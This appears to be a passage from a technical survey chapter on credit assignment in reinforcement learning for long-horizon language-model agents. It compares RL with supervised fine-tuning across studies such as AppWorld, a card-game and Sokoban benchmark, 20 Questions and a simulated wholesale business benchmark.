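AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, also tries out actions, but the expert finishes the run. The learner acts up to a random step and tries some action there, and the expert then takes over until the end. The reward from that step onward is an estimate of $Q^{\pi^E}(s,a)$, the action's value if the expert makes all later decisions. As in DAgger, the algorithm adds these estimates to its data, retrains the policy and repeats. But the policy now learns to keep the following loss small:

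$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big[\max_{a'}Q^{\pi^E}(s,a') - Q^{\pi^E}(s,a)\Big]$$

This puts AggreVaTe between imitation and RL. It needs an expert who can take over, as imitation with corrections does, and a reward, as RL does. The learner finds out how much each deviation changes the reward, which DAgger's labels don't show. The learner can also improve on the expert. If a trial order of ice cream brings in 200 euros more, even with the shopkeeper making every later decision, the learner can adopt it.

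However, these values depend on the expert's skill in later steps, so the value of a large order of fresh fish can be too high for a less skilled learner.

### Why longer runs give noisier credit

In the shop, every later day adds random variation to the reward-to-go. Suppose each day's profit varies by about 100 euros for reasons unrelated to Thursday's order. The total then varies by about 300 euros over 9 remaining days and about 900 over 81. The effect of the order is still 200 euros, so measuring it equally well takes nine times as many runs over 81 days as over 9.

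A score of 0 or 1 can't become noisier in this way, because its variance is never more than 0.25. But when more decisions share the score, each one usually affects it less. If one action raises the chance of success from 49 to 51 percent, measuring that difference with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 continuations of each action. The same noisy score sets the weight of every step in the run. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal for each action is 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but says elsewhere in the survey that no such multiplier holds in general. The noise also depends on the baseline, the kinds of runs the policy produces and how the gradients of different steps are related.

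*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's baseline adds to the problem. GRPO uses the average score from the start of the task as the baseline for every step. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of answering a question at the start, 90 percent after a successful search and 10 percent after a failed one. The table shows the average squared credit for the next step. A larger number means a noisier update, since the baseline doesn't change the average update.

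| Situation | No baseline | GRPO's baseline of 0.5 | Baseline equal to the current chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a successful search | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| After a failed search | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

After a failed search, using GRPO's baseline is worse than using no baseline. In a search experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that the mismatch could grow as they gave the agent more turns.

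Unlikely actions make the updates even noisier. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/p$, so a token with a probability of 0.001 can cause a very large update. Such tokens, including meaningless or repetitive ones, become more common over several rounds of tool output. In the same paper, GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed during long-horizon training, while PPO was steadier but slower because its critic had to learn first. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven question-answering tests, their average scores were similar, at 39.5 for GRPO and 40.5 for PPO. But GRPO's scores varied more across three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points compared with 1.5 for PPO.

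### Restarting from saved states

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, up to the end of July 2026. It classifies methods by what receives credit, such as a token, a turn or a whole agent, and by how they calculate the credit. It also grades the evidence behind the credit. Rerunning the task from a restored state gives the strongest evidence. Logged runs with explicit statistical assumptions give weaker evidence, and a model's account of what would have happened or a score that predicts success gives weaker evidence still.

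*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts but keeps the number of branches small. The agent makes eight attempts of a few steps each from one starting point. Attempts with the same sequence of actions count as reaching the same endpoint, and the agent finishes the task twice from each distinct endpoint.

Suppose five attempts reach endpoint X, from which both continuations succeed, and three reach Y, from which one of two succeeds. The estimated values are 1 for X and 0.5 for Y, and the average over the eight attempts is about 0.81. The steps leading to X get a credit of $+0.19$ and those leading to Y get $-0.31$. The method credits the later steps separately by comparing the two continuations from the same endpoint. The successful continuation from Y gets $+1$ and the failed one gets $-1$, while both continuations from X get zero. An early step's credit therefore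 depends on the endpoint it led to, and a single later mistake lowers that credit less.

Training starts near the end of a known successful run and moves the starting point backward as the agent improves. Later, the agent starts from the beginning and branches from situations it has reached itself. On WebShop, a simulated online store, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 74.7 percent of the time with this schedule alone and 80.2 percent when the separate credit was added. The 5.5-point gain is only about 1.4 times the final result's standard deviation of 3.9, and that deviation covers only repeated evaluations of one trained model.

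The branching took little computation because runs early in training start near the goal and are short, and by the end of the backward phase the eight attempts reached only 2.2 distinct endpoints on average. Du and colleagues report higher success than their comparison methods for the same number of environment steps. But the method requires successful runs to start from and an environment that the developer can reset to any point.

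### Judging steps with hindsight

Hindsight methods avoid new runs by asking how likely an action looks once the outcome is known. For a score of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\ \text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{V^{\pi}(s)}$$

In the branching example, the agent chose action A half the time, but 75 percent of the successful continuations began with A. The ratio of these two shares is 1.5, which equals A's value of 0.75 divided by the average value of 0.5. For B, the ratio is 0.5. A developer who knew what share of successful continuations began with each action could therefore work out the credit without branching.

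In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the agent's own model to estimate how much credit each action deserves. After a run, they add the successful outcome to the prompt and have the model recalculate the probability of each action it took. They divide each probability by the average for all actions in the run and add the resulting credit to GRPO's. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way succeeded 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.6 percent with GRPO alone. The recalculation took 8.3 percent of training time because the model didn't have to generate any new text.

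The exact formula divides by the action's original probability, so a routine step the model would have taken anyway gets a ratio of about 1. Dividing by the run's average instead is a shortcut, and it can give such a step a high score simply because the step is predictable. The ratio also doesn't help with harmless steps in failed runs, because the method multiplies it by the final reward, which is zero. Zhang classifies the result as a model's estimate of what would have happened, and notes that knowing the outcome doesn't by itself separate luck from contribution.

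In another use of hindsight, Jiang and colleagues convert each situation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the actions from successful runs with all the actions the agent took. Two differently worded searches for the same fact end up close together and get similar credit, so evidence for one also counts for the other. Sharing evidence this way introduces some bias but limits the noise, and the method can reward a useful search in a failed run. It averaged 44.1 on the seven question-answering tests, compared with 39.5 for GRPO, and the added calculations took about 0.8 percent of the time per training step.

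### Comparing cited steps across runs

Search agents often have to summarize their history because it no longer fits in the prompt. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent cite the turns that supplied the important evidence in each summary. The citations show which turns the agent treats as important, but the agent could cite every turn, so the method checks the citations against other runs of the same task.

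Two searches count as the same step if they return largely the same documents. If at least two successful runs cite a step and no failed run does, the step's positive credit gets a large boost. If both successful and failed runs cite it, its credit gets no boost. If at least two failed runs cite it and no successful run does, its penalty can be larger than usual.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 47.0 percent with this method, compared with 33.3 percent for GRPO and 41.4 percent for the best competing method. Using summaries but giving every step equal credit reached 36.9 percent, so part of the gain over GRPO probably came from managing the history better. The test has only 83 questions, so the lead over the best competing method is fewer than five questions.

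Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Accuracy fell to 38.6 percent with random citations and to 41.0 percent without the comparison across runs. It fell further, to 34.9 percent, when they removed only the extra punishment for repeated failures. Evidently, either the parts depend on one another or the test is too small for these differences to be reliable. The method can't prove that a step caused a failure. If two failed runs cite the same harmless search and no successful run does, the method punishes that search more than GRPO would.

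### Using the environment's replies

Environments often show right away whether an action did anything. In ALFWorld, the reply "Nothing happens" usually means that the agent wasted a step, while a reply beginning "You pick up" means that something changed. Huo and colleagues give the first kind of reply a score of $-1$ and the second a score of $+1$. They subtract more if the last few replies were all negative or included nothing positive. The combined score $C_h$ then changes the weight of the step's return $R_h$:

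$$\tilde R_h = \text{clip}(1+\lambda C_h,\ w_{\min},\ w_{\max})\,R_h$$

In this formula, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The method needs no extra runs and no second model. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 92.0 without reweighting, 91.4 with only the signal for recent history, and 95.3 when the signal for immediate replies was added. The history signal therefore didn't help by itself. Changing only the weight of the history signal moved the score between 89.9 and 95.3.

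A reply shows that an action had an effect, but not whether the effect was useful, so opening the wrong drawer gets the same positive score as opening the right one. Because the method multiplies the return, it also can't separate good steps from bad ones in a run whose return is zero.

### How much the finer credit is worth

It's hard to say which of these methods works best, because the reported results for GRPO itself differ. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on WebShop, Du and colleagues and Tan and colleagues list a GRPO success rate of 56.8 percent, while Huo and colleagues list 71.4 percent. All three groups copied their figures from earlier papers. The gap of nearly 15 points is larger than the 11.7 points by which Tan and colleagues' method beat GRPO on the same test. Some of the gap may come from differences in set-up, such as the step limit, which is 15 in Du and colleagues'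 experiments and 30 in Huo and colleagues'.

Zhang declines to rank methods across papers for this reason. Of the 42 papers Zhang read closely, only 10 had evidence from repeated training runs. Zhang also found no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computing is better used for many runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit, but guesses that precise credit helps more as tasks get longer.

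RL makes credit assignment possible, but on a long task the developer has to do many runs, restart from saved states, or accept a shortcut that sometimes credits the wrong step.

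## Comparing the two methods on the same tasks

Whether RL is worth the resources it requires depends on how much better an agent performs after RL than after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Most experiments that have trained agents with both methods report a clear advantage for RL, but the agents usually differed in more than the training method.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

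To compare the methods fairly, researchers should train two copies of one base model, one with each method, and test them with the same prompts on the same tasks. Both methods should use about the same amount of computing, including the attempts that RL generates. The source and quality of the demonstrations can also affect the results. In the planning study described earlier, GRPO helped only when some of the demonstrations were poor.

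RL usually starts from a model that has already had some SFT, so comparing the model before and after RL shows what RL adds to SFT, but not which method improves the model more with the same resources. To find that out, a developer would have to give a copy of the pre-RL model more SFT, using as much computing as the RL did.

Another useful control is SFT on the model's own successful runs. If RL also beats this control, its advantage can't come only from training on the model's own attempts instead of someone else's.

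### More questions than in training

In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer several questions in one run by searching Wikipedia. On each turn, the agent updates a short summary of what it knows, and the software deletes the older turns. The prompt therefore stays short even in a long run.

The RL version trained on two-question tasks and earned a point for each correct answer. The SFT version copied runs by GPT-4o that used the same kind of summary. It also trained on two-question tasks, but the researchers added some with one and three questions to help it generalize. The table shows the average number of correct answers per task, with the share of questions answered correctly in brackets.

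| Questions per task | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 (41%) | 0.300 (30%) |
| 2 | 0.709 (35%) | 0.433 (22%) |
| 3 | 0.976 (33%) | 0.648 (22%) |
| 4 | 1.120 (28%) | 0.626 (16%) |
| 6 | 1.630 (27%) | 0.088 (1%) |
| 8 | 1.870 (23%) | 0.027 (0.3%) |
| 16 | 1.900 (12%) | 0.000 (0%) |

The RL model was more accurate than the SFT model even on the two-question tasks that both had trained on. Both became less accurate as tasks got longer, but the SFT model's accuracy collapsed between four and six questions.

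The scoring may explain part of the collapse. A response gets zero if its tags don't match or if it lists the wrong number of answers. A model trained on examples with at most three answers might list four when there are sixteen questions, and score zero even if all four were right. The limit on turns also rose from 6 to 20 at six questions, and the agent gets a countdown of its remaining turns. The RL model handled the same changes, so it generalized better. But the scores don't show whether the SFT model failed at searching or only at formatting its answer.

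RL doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle more questions than it trained on. Search-R1, trained with RL on single questions, averaged 0.452 correct answers on two-question tasks, 0.064 on eight and 0.009 on sixteen. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no training on these tasks, averaged 0.87 on eight. Search-R1 keeps its whole history in the prompt, so the summaries may have helped the other RL agent as much as the two-question training did.

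The details of the reward also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues added a penalty for format errors, the RL agent's score on two questions fell from 0.709 to 0.466, only slightly above the SFT model's. GPT-4o may also have been a poor expert for working with its older turns deleted. In that setup, it scored 13.8 on WebShop, while an RL-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9.

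### New rules for familiar tasks

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, changed the rules of a task instead of its length. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images.

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the agent follows directions through city streets. It moved by compass directions such as "northeast" in training and by relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

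The table shows performance under the new rules. The card game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps the agent got right.

| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

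Compounding errors can't be the main reason accuracy per step fell from 80.8 to 1.3 percent, because a steady error rate would leave it unchanged. The SFT model had stopped following the rule in the prompt. The title's claim that RL generalizes fits navigation better than the card game, where the RL model still failed about 85 percent of the time.

Chu and colleagues plotted both methods against the compute they used, so unequal compute doesn't explain the gap between them. But the RL model started from an SFT checkpoint, received feedback from a program that checked its answers, and could try again. The training prompt also stated the same rule every time, so the SFT model could lower its loss without using the stated rule.

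*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the fixed prompt had caused the failure. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In training, the moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt renamed them, using names such as the numbers 1 to 4.

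A Qwen model trained by SFT on the right moves solved 98 percent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the moves were renamed. In a second test, the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words for the moves, and the model solved 93 percent of the puzzles. It could still solve Sokoban but did not follow what the prompt said about the moves, an example of a static heuristic.

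Lin and colleagues removed the habit without changing the training method. In each training example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and explained the words in the prompt. They also trained versions on demonstrations that included written reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent. The third column has the results for letters, numbers and random symbols.

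| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied prompts | 91 | 92 / 89 / 84 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| SFT with reasoning, fixed prompt | 100 | 73 / 80 / 22 | 53 | 57 | 28 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 97 / 98 / 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
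| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 76 / 69 / 55 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of new names but didn't help with harder puzzles. Reasoning helped most when there were two boxes, and combining reasoning with varied prompts did best.

This is good evidence that a fixed prompt caused much of SFT's failure, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the demonstrations with reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks. As in the earlier mathematics experiments with a realizable expert, SFT transferred behavior already learned through RL.

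The rewards in the RL version of Sokoban were also unusual. The model earned 1 for making the expert's move, 0.1 for a different move in the right format, and nothing extra for solving the puzzle, so it was learning to imitate an expert rather than learning from the consequences of its moves. In the card game, where correct solutions earned the most, SFT with reasoning and varied prompts still beat RL on most tests. The exception was a Llama model playing with five cards, which succeeded 37 percent of the time after RL and 23 percent after SFT. The results include no RL model trained with varied prompts.

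*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also examines the data as a possible cause, and tries to close the generalization gap between RL and SFT in vision-language models by filtering the SFT examples.

### Learning from 24 scenarios

A demonstration can complete a task and still be a bad example to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, including ones for email, payments and phone calls. The agent operates the apps by writing Python code and can take up to 40 turns in training. For example, it may have to send a reminder for every payment request that a roommate hasn't answered in 30 days, so it must first find out who the roommates are.

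Every trained version started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. RL used 24 scenarios with three variants each, and the reward was the share of a task's unit tests that the agent passed. The researchers' method, LOOP, limits updates as PPO does, but instead of a critic it uses the average score of the other attempts at the same task as its baseline. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

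| Training | Normal test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| SFT on solution programs | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| SFT on the model's own successes, one round | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| SFT on the model's own successes, many rounds | 58.3 | 32.8 |
| PPO with a critic | 50.8 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

SFT's poor result in the second row, 6.2 percent, comes from flaws in the demonstrations. These were solution programs that the benchmark's designers wrote to prove that the tasks are solvable, and some rely on information that an agent would have to look up. In one task, the agent has to read a text message to learn which movie recommendations to send, but the program has that information built in. The replies in the training data also contained only a confirmation that the code had run successfully. The model trained on these programs learned to act without looking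 anything up. It solved the training tasks almost perfectly but got worse at everything else.

SFT on the model's own successes is a much fairer comparison with RL. In the multi-round version, Chen and colleagues used as many attempts as the RL runs, kept only those that passed every test, trained on them with the ordinary SFT loss, and repeated the process with the improved model. This did as well as GRPO on the normal test but worse on the harder one. Much of RL's advantage over ordinary SFT can therefore come from training on the model's own recent attempts.

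LOOP did even better, perhaps because it also learns from failed and partly successful attempts. Its 13-point lead comes from its best training run, but over three training runs it averaged 66.4 percent on the normal test, 8 points above repeated SFT. When the researchers added GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the best result fell to 61.9 percent, so the choice of RL algorithm mattered about as much as the choice between RL and repeated SFT.

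LOOP training also made the agent better at recovering from mistakes. The agent gave up on 23 percent of failed calls to an app before training and about 8 percent afterwards. The trained agent read the apps' documentation about 60 percent more often.

### RL-trained agents in unfamiliar environments

If RL taught general skill at long tasks, an agent trained in one environment should also do better in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (a search task), TextCraft (a crafting game) and BabyAI (a grid world).

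The 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only 3.4 in the other four. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others.

RL generalized well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17 to 78. RL in one environment could also help in a similar one. Training on SearchQA raised the same model's WebShop score from 29 to 47, apparently because both require good search queries.

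Training on BabyAI, however, cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, but WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. RL, like SFT with a fixed prompt, therefore taught the agent to rely on something that never changed in training.

The study shows that RL's gains can be narrow, but not whether SFT's would have been narrower, because it compares the trained agents only with the original models.

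### How much better credit adds

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of better credit assignment from that of RL in general. Their agent plays 20 Questions, asking yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. They first trained small Qwen3 models by SFT on 8,918 filtered turns from Gemini 2.0 Flash, then trained two RL versions from that checkpoint on 1,000 other words.

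One version used GRPO and gave every question in a game the same credit. The other added a reward for each question that made the model more confident of the right word. If $b_t$ is the probability that the model gives the secret word after question $t$, the added reward is proportional to

$$\max\Big(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\ 0\Big)$$

For example, a question that raises the probability from 0.1 to 1 percent earns a reward of 2.3 before scaling, even if the agent loses the game. The table shows success rates on 433 new words.

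| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| SFT, then RL with credit for each question | 24.8% | 33.7% |

The two RL versions started from the same model and trained on the same words, so the difference of 8 to 9 points is good evidence that finer credit assignment helps. That difference is roughly as large as the gain from adding GRPO to SFT. But the method requires the right answer during training, which isn't available for every task.

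The gap between SFT and RL is harder to interpret because the RL models had all of the SFT model's training plus training on 1,000 more words. No version received further SFT on those words.

### A simulated wholesale business

The games and search tasks above take at most a few dozen turns. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a much longer test, SMB Bench, in which an agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler on 90 consecutive mornings, with up to 60 tool calls each morning. The agent sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants and caterers.

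Every morning starts a new conversation, so the agent has to rely on the business's records and its own notes. It can look up past sales, compare suppliers' offers and place orders. It can also set up shortfall cover, a standing instruction to buy missing goods on the local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter.

The harm from bad decisions is often delayed or hidden. When a shelf is empty, the records show low sales but not how many shoppers left without buying. A regular customer that gets less than it ordered buys less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10 percent short, the agent loses about two thirds of that customer's business. Emergency purchases keep the customer but use up cash that the agent needs for later stock.

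Each of the six businesses has three versions: a normal quarter, one in which customers react to short deliveries, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The three versions look identical on the first morning. Sixteen frontier models played each of the 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 scored runs.

| Buyer | Average result per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | +$16,923 |
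| Scripted expert | +$10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Fixed rules can do well on long tasks. Only three of the 16 models beat the fixed rule, even though it doesn't adapt when conditions change. The rule does well because its designers had already thought about consequences. It corrects past sales figures for hours when the shelf was empty, and it orders enough to cover the delivery time plus a day and a half.

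### Diagnoses without action

The models often wrote down what was wrong but did nothing about it. Bansal and colleagues studied nine of the models in detail and found 136 cases in which a model had written a forecast of demand for a product. In 107 of these, the model stocked less than 60 percent of its forecast. GPT-6 Astra wrote that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

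The simulator can replay any morning with a different decision. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that it should restock a product, but the models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed the episodes in the simulator with the noted orders placed, the result for the quarter improved by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

Customer losses showed the same pattern. The models connected falling orders with their own shortfalls in 69 of 323 quarters with customers who reacted to short deliveries. They then protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of those 69. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it in time.

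These counts include models that protected their customers early, but protection set up in the first two days doesn't count as a change of course. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had protected all its customers by day 14 and had no need to change course later. The results also can't show whether SFT or RL is responsible, because developers usually train current agents with both. But they resemble the knowing-doing gap in the bandit experiments, where Gemma2 models calculated the right choice and then made a different one.

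### Copying the best transcripts

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach the task to open models. For SFT, they collected 65,235 tool calls from 44 of the most profitable frontier runs and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on them. The loss per token on held-out data fell from 0.499 to 0.273, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the expert's tokens rose from about 0.61 to about 0.76.

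In the test, the model started from each of 24 saved situations from day 60 and ran the business to the end of the quarter. It broke down in 17 of these runs. Eleven ended with badly formed tool calls, four with violations of the tools' rules and two with responses that were too long. None of the 24 runs made more profit than the original frontier run.

Matching the expert's tokens more closely didn't make the agent usable, but its failures are weak evidence about its business judgment. In the seven runs it completed, it earned an average of $1,284 more than the untrained model, with an uncertainty of $1,763. The untrained model had beaten the original run in only one of 24 attempts.

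The SFT transcripts also contained the experts' tool calls but not the reasoning between them, because the companies that run frontier models keep most of their models' reasoning hidden. The student learned to make calls as often as the experts did, without the reasoning the experts had used to keep track of the situation.

The runs took around 1,000 calls, and any malformed call could end them, so even a low error rate could stop most runs. With a constant rate of about one fatal error in 800 calls, only 29 percent of runs would remain intact. GPT-6 Astra makes about 26 model calls a day, while an untrained Qwen3.8 model makes about 7. At 7 calls a day, the same error rate would leave about 76 percent of runs intact after 30 days. All-or-nothing scoring could therefore account for much of the failure, even without distribution shift.

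### Practicing from saved mornings

For RL, the researchers used the frontier runs as starting points instead of texts to copy. They picked a morning between day 60 and day 85, restored the situation and let a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model finish the quarter four times. A continuation earned 1 if it ended properly with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar R$ as the average reward of the four, the advantage of continuation $i$ was

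$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\bar R}$$

If only one of the four continuations in a group succeeds, it gets an advantage of $+3$ and the others get $-1$. Half of the 16 groups had mixed results, and the other half provided no learning signal, as in GRPO. The training run used 64 continuations and cost about $600.

Two other rewards worked badly. In an early attempt, the researchers rewarded single decisions about onion orders. The reward rose, but profit over 90 days fell because products share trucks, storage and cash. Another version rewarded profit in dollars and counted a crashed run as a loss of about $65,000, so any run that finished looked excellent by comparison, even if it had done poorly. From the same starting situations, the share of completed runs fell to 69 percent with this reward, compared with 94 percent with the pass-or-fail reward.

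The final test used a business that was not part of training. The model ran it for 12 quarters before RL and 12 quarters after, with the same prompt both times.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognized that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

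RL hardly changed how often the model recognized the problem, but it made the model act on its diagnosis more consistently. The trained model made $1,489 more profit, but the standard error is $1,133, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On another business, the trained model also earned more, but only because one untrained run had crashed and counted as a loss of $25,000. Among completed runs, the untrained model earned $859 more.

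Protecting customers consistently was also expensive. The trained model spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190. About 90 percent of the trained model's emergency spending went to goods it could have ordered from a wholesaler in time. It kept less than a day's stock on average, although deliveries took 1.3 days. Bansal and colleagues suspect it kept so little because a rule in the prompt limited how much it could stock. The training also never started before day 60, so the model never practiced building up stock early in a quarter.

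SMB Bench can't show which method is better, because almost everything differed between the SFT and RL experiments. The SFT model came from an older generation. Switching to the newer one raised profit by $2,944 on the same 24 saved situations without any training, and a better prompt added another $959. The SFT model's training examples contained no reasoning, while the RL model wrote its own. One test covered the last 30 days of a quarter, and the other covered whole quarters in a new business.

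Changes to the prompt may have mattered more than RL. On the business that the researchers used for development, they raised the untrained model's average result from −$8,599 to +$1,216, and RL then raised it to +$2,419. An early round of extra advice in the prompt lowered the result to −$15,188, as more runs broke down. The largest gain, to −$967, came from limiting the number of tool calls per response and leaving arithmetic to the database. The researchers then added rules they had worked out from the records of other businesses, such as protecting every customer from the first day, which raised the result to +$1,216. In working out these rules, the researchers did some of the credit assignment themselves.

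### What each study isolates

The table lists the most informative comparison in each study and the differences that limit what it can show about SFT and RL.

| Study | Most informative comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | RL and SFT from the same base model, on up to 16 questions | Whether each agent still works beyond its training length | Quality of GPT-4o's demonstrations; zero score for a wrong number of answers |
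| Chu and colleagues | RL and SFT under new rules | Effect of a rule change after training with one fixed rule | RL started from an SFT model and used feedback from a checker |
| Lin and colleagues | SFT with fixed and varied prompts | Effect of prompt variety | Reasoning came from an RL-trained model; RL in Sokoban rewarded the expert's moves |
| Chen and colleagues | RL and repeated SFT on the model's own successes | What RL adds once both methods use the model's own attempts | RL also used failed and partly successful runs |
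| Xi and colleagues | RL-trained agents at home and in new environments | How far RL's gains transfer | No SFT-trained agent |
| Auzina and colleagues | RL with credit for whole games and for single questions | Effect of finer credit | The SFT model trained on fewer words |
| Bansal and colleagues | One model before and after RL, with the same prompt | Effect of RL from saved situations on consistency | SFT used a different model, prompt and test, and its data lacked reasoning |

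## Choosing the order: demonstrations first, rewards second, and where each fails

RL learns from differences in reward, and on a long task there may be none because every attempt fails. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time. A run then succeeds with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6 percent. With GRPO, only about 5 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and the other groups would provide no learning signal.

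| Accuracy per step | Runs that succeed | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 98% | 13% | 68% |
| 99% | 37% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 55% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 95 to 99 percent makes useful groups about 20 times as common. Demonstrations can produce that improvement because SFT learns from every recorded step, even if the model could never have finished the run itself. At 99.9 percent, nearly half of the groups contain only successes, so the agent needs harder tasks.

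### A length at which rewards stop helping

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proved that SFT can learn tasks on which RL makes almost no progress. In its task, the model gets a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, and has to apply the operations in order. This is similar to working out the order of a deck of cards after a list of shuffles. The model can already carry out any single operation, but has to learn which one on the list comes next. RL gives a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise, while SFT shows the correct state after every operation.

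For a simple one-layer transformer, they proved that RL learns lists up to a certain fixed length. On lists more than twice that long, an untrained model is right only by chance, and the gradient that RL would follow is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{L_{\max}}\,d^{-cL}$$

Here $d$ is the number of possible states, $L_{\max}$ is the length of the longest list in the task and $c$ is a positive constant. With 1,000 states and $c = 0.1$, the factor $d^{-cL}$ is one millionth for 20 operations and one trillionth for 40. Nearly all the rewards at this stage come from lucky guesses, so they don't show the model which operations to use.

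SFT can learn much longer lists because it gives the model the correct state before each step and grades only that step. The model therefore gets useful training on step 40 even while it still can't get past step 3 by itself. This advantage depends on demonstrations that show the intermediate states. The theorem also assumes that the model has already mastered single operations, which a real agent may not have done.

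RL can get past the barrier without demonstrations if the training tasks include a range of lengths, each at most a fixed multiple of the one before. As the model masters short lists, it starts to succeed on slightly longer ones often enough to learn from them. With large gaps between the lengths, rewards on the next length stay near zero for a long time and then rise suddenly. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. In the planning study described earlier, GRPO likewise helped the weakest model only when trained on short tasks.

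### RL on recorded runs

Offline RL trains on recorded rewards, so it needs no new attempts. Many of its methods estimate the value at each step by adding the reward there to the predicted value at the next step. Errors in predictions for later steps therefore carry over to earlier ones.

Suppose each link in the chain adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction. Over 4,096 steps, the first value is off by about 410. If each link covers 64 steps instead, the chain has 64 links and the error is about 6.

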